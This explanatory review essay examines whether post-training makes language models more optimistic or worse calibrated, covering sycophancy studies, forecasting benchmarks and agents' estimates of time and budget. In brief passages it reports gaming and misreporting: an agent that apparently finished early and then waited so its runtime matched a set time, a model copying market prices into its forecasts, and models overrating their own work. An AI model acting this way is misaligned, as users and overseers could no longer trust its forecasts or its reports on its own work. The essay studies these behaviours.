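The posts state an opinion, so they give a better test of sycophancy than changing "a person" to "you". An assistant that simply agreed with users more than other people do would write gloomier replies than they do to a pessimistic post. Balasubramaniam and colleagues found the opposite. On posts that the base probe scored as pessimistic, the assistant's replies were still more hopeful than the human ones, by 0.10 with the base probe and 0.27 with the tuned one. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 0.13, but its tables consistently put it near 0.27.)

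Some of the posts classified as pessimistic may not have been. The base probe's scores for posts clustered fairly close to the dividing line of 0.5, so it probably misclassified a number of mildly hopeful posts as pessimistic. Such errors would make the gap on pessimistic posts look more like the gap on optimistic ones. But they would have to be very common to explain the whole gap on pessimistic posts, which was nearly as large as the gap on optimistic posts with one probe and slightly larger with the other.

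OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini showed the same pattern on 2,000 posts, with a gap of 0.42 overall and 0.17 on pessimistic posts. However, it acted as its own probe, and it has no public base version for comparison.

### How much of the hopeful tone was already in the base model?

The table gives each Mistral checkpoint's gap from the human replies, averaged over three temperature settings. The human replies cancel out in the last column, so it doesn't depend on how hopeful people were, which is still unresolved.

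| Probe | Base model minus people | Tuned model minus people | Tuned minus base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base Mistral | +0.022 | +0.108 | +0.086 |
| Tuned Mistral | +0.221 | +0.265 | +0.044 |

The tuned model is more hopeful on both probes. The base model already has about a fifth of the tuned model's gap when measured with the base probe (first row), but more than four-fifths when measured with the tuned probe (second row). These results could therefore be cited to support either pretraining or post-training as the cause of the optimism.

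The results at a temperature of 1 deserve the most weight, because a model then samples from its own probabilities without sharpening them. At this temperature, the difference between the checkpoints was larger (0.12 with the base probe and 0.07 with the tuned one), and the base model's replies were no more hopeful than people's when measured with the base probe.

The tuned model was more bullish than the base model in ten of the twelve comparisons in Balasubramaniam and colleagues' table, although they write that it was more bullish in all specifications. The base model was more bullish in the other two, at temperatures of 0 and 0.5, when both models had to reply as professional investors and the tuned model was the probe. The professional prompt made the tuned model less bullish but had little effect on the base model, which may follow such instructions less well.

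The tuned model also wrote more decisively. It used words like "clearly" and "definitely" about three times as often as the base model, and its replies were a quarter shorter. To separate decisiveness from optimism, Balasubramaniam and colleagues describe a reply's hopefulness $m$ with a small formula:

$$m=\frac{(1-\tau)\,p_0+\tau r-\gamma/2}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $r$ is how hopeful the post is and $p_0$ is the model's default view of shares, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight $\tau$ sets how far the model follows the post, and $\gamma$ sets how decisively it writes.

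Suppose a mildly pessimistic post has $r=0.4$, with $\tau=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.2$. If the default is 0.7, the blended view is 0.55 and decisive writing raises the reply to 0.56. If the default is a neutral 0.5, the blended view is 0.45 and decisive writing lowers the reply to 0.44. Decisiveness moves the reply further from 0.5 in whichever direction the blended view already leans, much as preference tuning can push probabilities away from 50%. A pessimistic post therefore gets a hopeful reply only if the default is hopeful.

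With the base probe, the tuned model was more hopeful than the base model across the whole range of posts, including pessimistic ones. This suggests tuning raised the default level of hopefulness. But if the base model's replies to the pessimistic posts were already slightly hopeful, more decisive wording alone could have produced the same result. Scoring the replies separately for hopefulness and decisiveness would help to distinguish the two explanations.

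A more hopeful model might also be more realistic if the shares did well. Balasubramaniam and colleagues checked whether higher scores went with higher returns over the following days. In the main analysis, the scores from the tuned model's replies did, though not for small companies or for posts matched to a later day's return. This only tests whether the scores rank shares usefully. A model could rank every share correctly and still overestimate each one's chance of rising by 20 percentage points.

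### The tuned Mistral model probably had no preference tuning

The model tested in the investor study doesn't fit an RLHF explanation well, even though the study discusses how human raters might reward agreeable answers. *Mistral 7B* (2023), which introduced both checkpoints, describes the tuned version as a "simple and preliminary demonstration" made by fine-tuning the base model on public instruction datasets. Its account of the fine-tuning mentions no preference data, reward model or reinforcement learning.

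The difference between the two Mistral checkpoints is therefore best explained by instruction tuning together with the chat format used to prompt the tuned model. Balasubramaniam and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of the different parts of post-training. If the result holds up, a model can become more optimistic just by learning to imitate example replies, before any training that rewards replies people prefer.

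Preference tuning could still have contributed indirectly. Some public instruction datasets, such as Alpaca, contain replies written by other companies' assistants. A model trained on these replies could copy a hopeful tone that the assistant acquired through preference tuning. Testing this would require training two copies of the same base model, one on replies written by people and the other on replies from a preference-tuned assistant.

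### Approving weak research proposals

Neither study compared its models' answers with a known result for each question. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by using reviewers' judgements. It reconstructs the research proposals behind papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, leaving out the results. The reviewers had judged the methods sound in 641 cases and weak in 458. A model had to label each proposal as having high or low soundness.

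On average, twelve assistants approved 92% of the sound proposals and 74% of the weak ones, or about 84% of all proposals. The reviewers approved 58%, so the signed error was about +26 points. The question names both possible labels, so a habit of agreeing with the outcome named can't explain this error.

The reviewers had seen the full papers, so some of the weaknesses may not have been visible in the proposals. To check this, Ho and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the same text given to the models. The assistants still approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers judged weak.

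Changing the instructions reversed the error. When Ho and colleagues told the assistants to choose low soundness unless a proposal was clearly strong, the assistants approved only 20% of the weak proposals and 36% of the sound ones, or about 29% of the total, for a signed error of −29 points. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal in the set. The optimism therefore depends heavily on how much evidence the prompt requires, and a base model and an assistant could easily interpret the same prompt as requiring different amounts.

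These figures come from finished assistants, so they can't show whether post-training caused the optimism. A test on a matched pair would need approval rates for both sound and weak proposals. A base model that approved 80% of proposals regardless of their content would approve about 80% of the weak ones. Measured on weak proposals alone, it would look as optimistic as an assistant that used the content but judged it too generously.

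## Do tuned models forecast events and quantities worse?

The studies in which post-training harmed calibration mostly used questions with known answers. Forecasts are harder, because a model has to judge how far the future will resemble the past. Errors in forecasting a quantity can also vary greatly in size, from 10% to a factor of a million. Few researchers have given the same forecasting task to a base model and its tuned version. Two studies from 2026 did so on a large scale, one with simulated epidemics and the other with people's choices in games.

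### Scoring a forecast of a quantity

The Brier score applies to yes-or-no questions. For a quantity, such as the number of online orders in the clothing store's first month, forecasters often use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int \big(F(z)-\mathbb{1}[z\ge y]\big)^2\,dz$$

Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the quantity will be $z$ or less, $y$ is the actual value, and $\mathbb{1}[z\ge y]$ is 1 when $z$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. For each $z$, the squared term is the Brier score for the question "Will the quantity be $z$ or less?" The integral adds up these scores over all values of $z$, and a lower total is better.

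Suppose one forecaster gives the shop equal chances of 100 and 200 orders, another gives it equal chances of 100 and 1,000, and the shop gets 100. The first forecaster's penalty is 0.25 for each order between 100 and 200, or 25 in total. The second's is 0.25 for each order between 100 and 1,000, or 225. A yes-or-no test can miss a very large overestimate like the second. If the only question is "Will the shop get more than 150 orders?", both forecasters answer 50% and get a Brier score of 0.25.

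### Llama 3.1 and the simulated epidemics

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) of the Forecasting Research Institute used this score in *Is Capability a Liability?* to compare the base and instruct versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 at 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. They simulated 100 epidemics in populations of 100,000 to a million. Infections grow quickly at first, and cases fall after a public-health intervention cuts transmission by 30–70% sometime between day 70 and day 149. The models received daily case counts for the first 60 days and had to forecast up to 210 days ahead.

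Both versions got the same prompt, which contained only the past numbers, with no instructions or chat format. Each model continued every series ten times, and those ten continuations formed its forecast. The instruct model is normally used with a chat format, so a user might get different forecasts from it than this test did.

The table shows forecast errors 210 days ahead. The last column gives the share of series on which the instruct model's error was at least ten times the base model's.

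| Series and model size | Median CRPS, base | Median CRPS, instruct | Error at least 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemics, 70B | 190 | 230 | 41% |
| Epidemics, 405B | 680 | 23,000 | 63% |
| Straight-line growth, 70B | 5.3 | 6.4 | 0% |
| Straight-line growth, 405B | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0% |

Post-training made the epidemic forecasts significantly worse at both model sizes, 70B and 405B. The forecasts also got worse with scale, even without post-training. The 405B base model's median error was more than three times the 70B base model's and also higher than the 70B instruct model's.

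Tuning increased error more in longer forecasts. No epidemic had a tenfold increase in error at 16 days, but at 90 days 27% did with the 70B models and 51% with the 405B models. At 210 days, the 405B instruct model's average error was about 36 quadrillion cases, even with the most extreme series trimmed. No simulated population was larger than a million, but the model's input was only a series of numbers that didn't indicate this limit.

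At 70B, post-training made the error at least ten times larger for 41% of the epidemics but hardly changed the median error. Merrill and colleagues conclude that post-training did little harm to the forecast for a typical epidemic at that size, but the medians for the two versions can come from different epidemics. Post-training may have mostly worsened forecasts that were already poor, or improved enough of the others to keep the median from rising. The researchers don't report how many errors became ten times smaller.

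On the straight-line series, post-training raised the 70B model's median error by about 20% and left the 405B model's unchanged. These control series neither curved upwards nor crashed, so they can't show which feature caused the trouble with epidemics. A separate experiment with finished assistants suggests that a crash alone isn't enough to cause it. More capable assistants made better forecasts on series that grew in a straight line and then dropped, but worse ones on the epidemics. Nobody tested series in which fast growth continued, where steep extrapolation would have been right.

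Merrill and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Gruver and colleagues, in which the chat version of Llama 2 had a worse CRPS than the base version on Darts, a collection of time series.

### Overcommitment to a trend

The models predicted too many infections because they extended a trend too far. This wasn't optimism, since a larger epidemic is unwelcome. The models also had no information that the numbers were infections, so they couldn't have favoured a welcome outcome. The same forecasts would have looked far too optimistic if the numbers had been the shop's weekly orders, and far too gloomy if they had been weekly complaints.

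A researcher could test for optimism by giving the pretrained and tuned models identical numbers, labeled as orders in one prompt and complaints in another. If post-training raised the forecasts for orders more than those for complaints, it would have added optimism as well as overcommitment.

Merrill and colleagues tested whether labeling the data helped tuned assistants forecast, with mixed results. More capable assistants made worse forecasts from unlabeled COVID-19 case counts, but better ones when the prompt named the country and starting date. Naming the country and period made no difference to hyperinflation forecasts, although the assistants identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases when the researchers asked about it directly. When given Brazilian prices from the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilize them but still followed the trend, and its median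 forecast was about seven million times too high. The students in Buehler and colleagues' study similarly set aside their own track records.

The Llama comparison can't isolate preference tuning, because Meta hasn't released the checkpoints between the pretrained and finished models.

A worse CRPS doesn't always mean worse calibration, either. If a model's forecasts are calibrated, the outcome should fall below its 90th percentile 90% of the time. When 28 finished assistants forecast the course of a strategy game, the outcome fell below that percentile only 61% of the time on average. More capable assistants came closer to 90%, yet had worse CRPS on long-range forecasts because their overestimates were much larger. Merrill and colleagues don't report this check for the Llama pairs, so the experiment shows that post-training made the errors bigger, but not whether it made the models' stated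 ranges less reliable.

### Predicting what people will do

A project's finishing date depends partly on people's behaviour, such as whether a supplier keeps a promise or an owner gives up after a setback. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 matched pairs of models on 10,050 decisions people made in multi-round games. In one game, a buyer decides up to 20 times whether to trust a seller who profits from every sale, whether the product is good or bad. In the others, players divide a sum of money, negotiate a price, or choose whether to cooperate or coordinate with another player.

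The researchers gave each model the rules and history of a game people had played, up to a decision, and read the token probabilities of the possible choices, such as "accept" and "reject". For each pair of models and type of game, the model whose probabilities correlated more strongly with people's choices won the comparison.

| Decisions | Base model wins | Tuned model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
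| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The first row covers 235 of 480 possible comparisons. Shapira and colleagues dropped a comparison if either model gave less than 80% of its probability to the permitted choices, or if neither model predicted people's choices reasonably well. Changing these cut-offs didn't change the overall result. Prompt format doesn't explain the result either, because base models still won about five times as often as tuned models when both received plain text and when both received the tuned model's chat format. In bargaining games, the median gap in correlation between base and tuned versions was 0.22 for models under 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for models of 14 billion or more.

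Which type of model does better seems to depend mostly on the history of the game. In the first round of the bargaining games, before either player had reacted to the other, tuned models won 61 comparisons to 32, but from the second round on, base models won 82 to 4. The same reversal occurred in negotiation and persuasion games.

Shapira and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how people ought to behave from how they do. A model tuned on raters' approval may predict that people will be fairer and more sensible than they are. In one-shot games, tuned models' predictions were closer than base models' to the Nash equilibrium, the textbook solution in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, and people's choices were also fairly close to it. After several rounds, people retaliate, bluff and hold grudges, and the equilibrium predicts their choices less well. The results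 also count against the idea that post-training simply destroys knowledge of human behaviour, because tuned models would then have been less accurate than base models in every setting.

If this explanation carries over to projects, a tuned model might expect the shop owner to photograph her stock in the first week because the plan requires it. A base model might better predict her next step after she has missed two deadlines and quarrelled with her web developer. But people usually ask for a schedule before the work starts, when there is no such history, and tuned models did better at that stage of the games. The study therefore gives some reason to try base models for updating a forecast partway through a project, but little reason to prefer them for the first estimate. None of the games involved finishing a piece of work, so even the use of base models for updates needs testing.

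Correlation also doesn't measure optimism. If one model gives three owners a 20%, 40% and 60% chance of finishing on time and another gives them 50%, 70% and 90%, their estimates will have the same correlation with the outcomes, even though the second model is 30 points more optimistic about every owner. We can use Shapira and colleagues' results to judge which model better distinguishes likely choices from unlikely ones, but not whether its probabilities are too high.

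### Tuned models in forecasting tournaments

Early tests of assistants on real events seemed to confirm the calibration loss. In *Are language models good at making predictions?*, the blogger dynomight (2023) asked GPT-4 about 5,000 questions from the prediction market Manifold. Events that GPT-4 gave a 20% chance happened about 35–40% of the time, and events it gave an 80% chance happened about 60–75% of the time. Its forecasts were overconfident rather than optimistic, because they were too extreme in both directions.

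In 2024, Metaculus found a different pattern when it compared AI bots with professional forecasters. The professionals were willing to go below 2% or above 90%, while the bots stayed closer to 50%. One reader suggested that tuning had spoiled the bots' calibration and asked whether anyone had entered a base model. Metaculus staff were still reading the winners' documentation and hadn't found a base model entry. A forecaster who knows less should stay closer to 50%, so the bots' caution isn't evidence of poor calibration.

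Post-trained systems have since caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on yes-or-no questions. The main evidence comes from ForecastBench, which compares the two groups' predictions of events that haven't happened yet. In 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5, which had a Brier score of 0.101. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters.

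The institute's caveats are substantial. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems. The leading entry, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. Combining forecasts could hide weaknesses in the individual models. For example, *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the answers of Llama 2's chat version depended more on the wording of the question than the base version's did. Averaging over many prompts would remove some of that variation.

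### The dispute over copied market prices

About half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and the prompts for these normally include the current market price, so a model can get a respectable score by repeating it. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts, raised this objection in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, quoting the institute's own finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. GPT-4.5 submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

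After the July announcement, the company replied in *Not So Fast* that the institute still hadn't addressed the copying. It also objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone in 2024 and had little chance to update their forecasts, although they normally rely on discussion and updating.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated how much forecasters improved on the market price they were given in the prompt. Of 527 entries with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored significantly worse than that price. None scored significantly better after he corrected for running 527 tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. The institute had also run its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the price. The scores below use an index on which perfect forecasts earn 100 and always answering 50% earns 50.

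| Forecast | Typical index score |
|---|---|
| Baseline models without the market price | 51.5 |
| Baseline models with the market price | 68.1 |
| The market price itself, unchanged | 70.9 |

Without the market price, the typical baseline model hardly did better than someone who always answers 50%. When it was given the price, it did slightly worse than someone who just copied it. These baseline runs span many models and had none of the tools that tournament systems use, so they are weak evidence of how well the best systems of 2026 forecast. Dominus also points out that a forecast close to the market price isn't necessarily copied from it, and that the superforecasters had the price too.

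Copied prices can't explain the results on ForecastBench's other questions, which the institute generates from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. Seventeen systems ranked above the superforecasters on these questions in the preliminary results. But these questions are also yes-or-no, so they could miss the kind of error that Merrill and colleagues found in the strategy game, where more capable assistants had better Brier scores on yes-or-no questions but a worse CRPS on long-range forecasts of quantities. The institute plans to add questions answered with a range of values.

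Results from Metaculus make it harder to dismiss the improvement as copying. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals' lead had been about 20 points. In September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times). The article also describes FutureSearch, a company whose portfolio gained 6% in about three months by betting where its AI disagreed with the market. A system that only copied prices would have no such bets to make, though the gain could also have been luck.

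### No base model to compare with

These results show that a preference-tuned system can forecast well. It's unclear whether the tuning helped or hurt, because no leading entry is known to use a base model for its forecasts. A base model given the same searches and averaging might do better or worse.

Some developers also train models on resolved forecasts, which can offset earlier damage. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), this reduced a Qwen model's calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128. The paper uses "base" to mean the model before this training, not a model without post-training, so the result doesn't compare a pretrained checkpoint with an assistant.

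The shop owner's question is also conditional, unlike most tournament questions. She wants to know how likely the shop is to make a profit if she builds it, and perhaps how hiring a developer would change that. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026), written after conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a test from about a year earlier in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts expected gradual improvement but wouldn't guess whether the systems had yet overtaken the average smart person. A good record on elections and interest rates is therefore only weak evidence that an assistant can predict what will happen if she goes ahead.

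## Schedules, durations and budgets

No published study appears to have asked a pretrained checkpoint and its preference-tuned version how long the same projects will take. Existing tests of time and cost estimates used finished assistants, so they can show whether an assistant's estimates are too high or too low, but not whether preference tuning is the reason.

The tests also cover different quantities. Suppose the owner of the clothing store gives part of the work to an AI agent, a model that can run software and work through many steps by itself. She may want to know how long she will need to photograph the stock, how long the agent will need to build the product pages, and, once the agent is halfway through, how much more it will spend. Today's leading models tend to overestimate their own runtime and underestimate how much more they will spend. Their estimates of people's time are the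 most useful to the owner, but the tests described here did not compare them with records of how long people took.

### Tasks that take seconds

Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, gave four models 68 tasks, from writing a "hello world" program to implementing a search-pattern engine. Each model first estimated how many seconds it would need. Garikaparthi measured the time from sending the request to receiving the full reply, which ranged from 1 to 90 seconds.

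| Model | Median ratio of estimated to actual time | Correlation between estimated and actual time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 |

The two OpenAI models gave time estimates that were 4 to 7 times too long, often predicting tens of seconds to minutes for work that took less than ten seconds. The two smaller open models gave estimates that were too short, so the figure of 4 to 7 times in Garikaparthi's summary of the paper doesn't apply to them.

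The direction of this error depends partly on the hardware. OLMo3-7B's median estimate was 55% of the actual time. On a computer twice as fast, it would be 110%, and the model would look slightly pessimistic instead of optimistic. A computer only about 28% faster would remove Qwen3-8B's median error. GPT-5 would have to run six times more slowly for its estimates to be right, so its error is harder to attribute to the hardware.

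OLMo3-7B's estimates were almost unrelated to how long the tasks took. They were 1.15 times the actual time on trivial tasks and 1.79 times on easy ones, but 0.69 times on hard tasks and 0.39 times on very hard ones. A model that gives similar estimates for everything will overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones, even if it is not generally optimistic.

Garikaparthi also asked the models which of two tasks would take longer. In 11 of the pairs, the task labelled harder was the quicker one. GPT-5 chose correctly in only two of these, which suggests it judged duration by apparent difficulty. The other three models scored close to chance on these pairs. With four models and 11 pairs, one score as low as GPT-5's could be luck.

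### Tasks that take minutes or hours

Estimates could be poor for ten-second tasks and still be useful for longer ones. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested three recent agents on 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, including exam questions, programming, office software and machine-learning research. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ran in OpenAI's Codex, and Claude Fable 5.1 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Both programs give a model tools to act on a computer.

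The researchers asked each agent how many minutes a task would take it. In a separate session, they gave it the task with no time limit and measured how long it worked. Separate sessions matter because an agent can otherwise make its own forecast come true. When they asked agents to work for a set time, Astra stopped within 5% of that time in 63% of runs. In some of those runs, it appeared to finish the task early and then waited.

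| Agent | Median forecast | Median runtime | Share of forecasts that were too long | Average ratio of forecast to runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 83% | about 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 66% | 1.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 63% | 1.3 |

The last column gives geometric means, which correspond to log errors, as defined earlier, of about +1.10, +0.34 and +0.26. All three are positive, the opposite of the planning fallacy in people.

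Individual forecasts were less accurate than these averages suggest. Fable 5.1's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6. Most of that error was scatter, with only a mild tendency to estimate too long. Sol's were typically off by a factor of 3.8, and much of that error came from consistent overestimation.

All three agents had the same median forecast, although Fable 5.1's median runtime was twice Sol's. This suggests that the forecasts reflected the kind of task more than the agent's speed.

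### Are short tasks overestimated and long ones underestimated?

People tend to overestimate short intervals and underestimate long ones, a pattern known as Vierordt's law. To look for it in the forecasts, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fitted a line to the logarithms of forecast and runtime:

$$\ln \hat t=\alpha+\beta\ln t+\varepsilon$$

Here $\hat t$ is the forecast, $t$ is the runtime and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. Forecasts grow in proportion to runtime if $\beta$ is 1 and don't depend on it if $\beta$ is 0.

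In a preliminary study, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to rebuild existing programs from scratch, and both forecast about an hour and a half for most of the tasks. The value of $\beta$ was 0.24 for Opus 4.8 and 0.19 for GPT-5.5. With a $\beta$ of 0.24, a task that took ten times as long got a forecast only 1.7 times as long. Opus 4.8's runs took between 10 and 177 minutes, so a 90-minute forecast would be nine times the length of its shortest run and about half the length of its longest.

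On average, Opus 4.8 looked well calibrated, with a mean forecast of 99 minutes and a mean runtime of 85. GPT-5.5's mean forecast was 72 minutes and its mean runtime was 17.5. GPT-5.5 seems to have done worse mostly because it worked for less time. On the runs that Opus 4.8 finished in under 25 minutes, its forecasts were about as far off as GPT-5.5's for the same tasks.

This pattern was much weaker in the main study, where $\beta$ was 0.89 for Fable 5.1 and Sol, and 1.12 for Astra. At 0.89, a task ten times as long gets a forecast 7.8 times as long. Fable 5.1's fitted forecasts become too short only when a task is about 11 times as long as its average task. Sol's do not become too short at any realistic task length, and Astra's overestimates grow slightly as tasks get longer.

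The difference may come from the choice of tasks. The preliminary study used one kind of programming job, while the main study's tasks ranged from exam questions to days of research. An agent that simply estimated the usual duration for each kind of task would have a $\beta$ near 1 in the main study, even if its estimates didn't distinguish quick programming jobs from slow ones. Fitting the line separately for each benchmark would test this explanation.

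### Runtime is not always time to completion

An agent's runtime ends when it stops working, even if the task is unfinished. On the program-rebuilding jobs, Sol often stopped after about 30 minutes, however complex the program was. It averaged 82.0%, while Claude Opus 5 worked for a median of 93 minutes and scored 96.8%. If Sol forecast an hour but stopped after half an hour with the work unfinished, an hour might have been a reasonable estimate for doing the job properly.

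Some tasks have no completion time to compare with a forecast. In the experiment with set working times, Fable 5.1 failed all 36 attempts at CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the results of published research. If an agent gave up early in a similar failed run, the forecast would still count as too long.

Stopping early probably doesn't explain the whole overestimate. Giving an agent about 16 times as much time raised its score on only about a quarter of tasks, so most runs that stopped early would have gained little from continuing. Reporting forecast errors separately for successful runs would show how much of the overestimate remains.

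Another experiment suggests that the agents lacked information about their own speed. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked them how long 23 finished runs had taken. Sol's answers were typically off by a factor of 1.07 when it could see the ordinary record of its work, which contains timestamps and step durations. When the researchers removed these clues, the typical error rose to a factor of 5.38 for Sol and about 2.6 for both Astra and Fable 5.1. Much of the increase for Sol and Astra came from short exam questions. Excluding those, all three agents were typically off by a factor of between 1.4 and 2.0.

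### How much budget remains

An agent's user may care more about how much a task costs than how long it takes. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict how much they still had to spend. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, worked on box-pushing puzzles, questions that required several searches, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. The researchers mostly measured the budget in tokens, but in the warehouse they measured money, time and storage space.

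The researchers first let each model work without a budget and recorded how much it used. They then replayed the run to the same model one turn at a time, told it how much it had used so far, and asked for a range for how much more it would need. The model could also answer that the task was impossible. Because the run was already recorded, making the estimates did not add to the measured usage.

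For all 20 combinations of model and task type, and at every stage of the work, ranges that missed the true figure were more often too low than too high. The share of ranges that contained the true figure varied by combination, from zero to about half. On runs that eventually failed, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

The direction of the error is therefore clear, but a count of misses doesn't measure its size. Suppose a task usually takes 1,000 tokens, but one time in five the agent gets stuck and uses 5,000. An estimate of 900 to 1,100 would be right four times out of five and too low the rest of the time, and average use would be 1,800 tokens. An owner who budgeted for the most likely number would run short for the same reason that building projects run late when their planners assume no mishaps.

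Even these optimistic estimates were useful for deciding when to stop a run. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping a run the first time the model rated it impossible would save 28–64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, but lower the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Further training on budget estimates also helped. On the puzzles, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's ranges contained the true cost 10.5% of the time before this training and 47% afterwards. The paper calls the starting model "base", but it was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training, so the experiment doesn't compare a pretrained checkpoint with an assistant. It does support the view that training on outcomes can reduce optimism, at least on familiar tasks. On a different kind of task, trained models kept only 17–36% of the reward they had earned on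 the original one.

### How both errors can occur together

Overestimating minutes and underestimating tokens may look contradictory, but an agent's runtime depends on both the amount of work and the speed at which it works. If $n$ is the number of tokens and $s$ the average number of seconds per token, including time spent waiting for tools, then

$$\frac{\hat t}{t}=\frac{\hat n}{n}\times\frac{\hat s}{s}$$

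Suppose an agent predicts that a task will take half as many tokens as it needs, but that each token will take six times as long as it does. Its time estimate will be $0.5\times 6=3$ times the actual time, the same as Sol's average error. The agent would be optimistic about the amount of work but pessimistic about its own speed.

The studies also asked for estimates at different points, but that probably isn't the main reason their results differ. Lin and colleagues mostly asked partway through the work. In a pilot on the puzzles and search questions, they asked all five models for one token estimate at the start, and the estimates were again too low more often than too high.

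Other explanations remain possible because the two studies used different models and tasks. Researchers could test the one above by asking the same agent to estimate both tokens and minutes before the same set of runs. If it underestimated the tokens and overestimated the minutes, it would have to be underestimating its speed by more than it underestimated the amount of work.

### How long a person will take

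Asking a model how long a task would take a person avoids the problem of the model's own speed. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol how long a task would take a skilled human professional, a frontier AI agent or the model itself. Fable estimated that the professional would take about four times as long as Fable itself, and Sol estimated about three times as long. Replacing "complete" with "finish" changed the estimates by only about 10%, much less than these differences.

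The models therefore predicted a larger speed advantage over people on longer tasks. They predicted no advantage on short tasks and about a tenfold one on the longest. The lack of a predicted advantage on short tasks would help explain why GPT-5 and GPT-4o predicted minutes for work that took seconds.

Fable estimated that rebuilding LuaJIT, a fast implementation of the Lua programming language, would take it 480 minutes and a person 240,000 minutes (4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work). When estimating how long a person would take, the models sometimes named the program's original author. Some of these estimates may therefore draw on accounts of real projects, which are a better source than plans if they record how long the work took.

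The researchers had no records of how long people took on these tasks, so they couldn't tell whether the estimates were too long or too short, or by how much. An estimate three times as long as the model's estimate for itself could still be half the time a professional would need.

An earlier paper, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), tested 20 models of that period, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, for 30 human biases. In the planning-fallacy test, a model decides what percentage of the available time to allocate to an invented project. It then answers a second version of the question, which also gives the percentage by which similar projects overran. The test counts too small a change in the allocation as evidence of the planning fallacy, so it doesn't measure accuracy either.

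Suppose a project needs 60% of the available time. One model allocates 80% whether or not it is told about the overruns. That is enough time, but the test penalizes the model for not adjusting. Another model allocates 20% without that information and 30% with it. It adjusts more, but 30% is only half the time needed.

The test measures whether a model uses evidence about past delays. Ignoring such evidence is part of the planning fallacy, but Malberg and colleagues say they had no true completion times to compare the estimates with. A model could pass by adjusting a very inaccurate first estimate, or fail because its first estimate already allowed for delays.

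### Can a wish to please explain these errors?

GPT-5 overestimated its own runtime by a factor of six, and Sol by a factor of three. Preference tuning that taught assistants to please users with short schedules can't explain these errors, because it should make their estimates too short. A better explanation is that the models learned durations from text about people, most of which describes work done at human speed.

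The identical median forecasts in the agent study and the missing allowance for speed on short tasks give this explanation some support but don't prove it. Post-training could also have taught the models to add a safety margin, or the training text could describe older, slower AI systems. Testing a pretrained checkpoint might have separated these possibilities, but neither study did so.

An assistant can be too pessimistic about how long a job will take and too optimistic about the quality of its work, so a test of one is a poor guide to the other. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their runtimes on the program-rebuilding jobs but overrated the quality of their finished work by an average of 20 percentage points. Opus 5 usually underrated its own work.

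For the clothing store, the same training text could lead to errors in both directions. Suppose it contains many plans that allow three weeks for setting up an online shop. Three weeks is far too long an estimate of the runtime if an agent can build the site in an hour, but it is only half the time the owner needs if she takes six weeks to choose suppliers, photograph the stock and arrange deliveries. An assistant that overestimates machine time may therefore still give her too short a schedule.

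They don't rule out an effect of preference tuning either. Suppose a job takes an agent 6 minutes, but its base model estimates 60 and the preference-tuned version estimates 15. The tuned model's estimate is still two and a half times the actual duration, but tuning has shortened it by three-quarters. A shift towards shorter, more pleasing estimates would then have also made them more accurate, and testing only the tuned model would show the remaining overestimate but not the shift.

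## Getting comparable estimates from a model that does not follow instructions

To find out whether tuning made an assistant's estimates more optimistic, a researcher needs estimates from its base model, which may continue the prompt instead of answering it. Each workaround can shift the estimate, sometimes by more than the difference the researcher is looking for.

### Replies that are not answers

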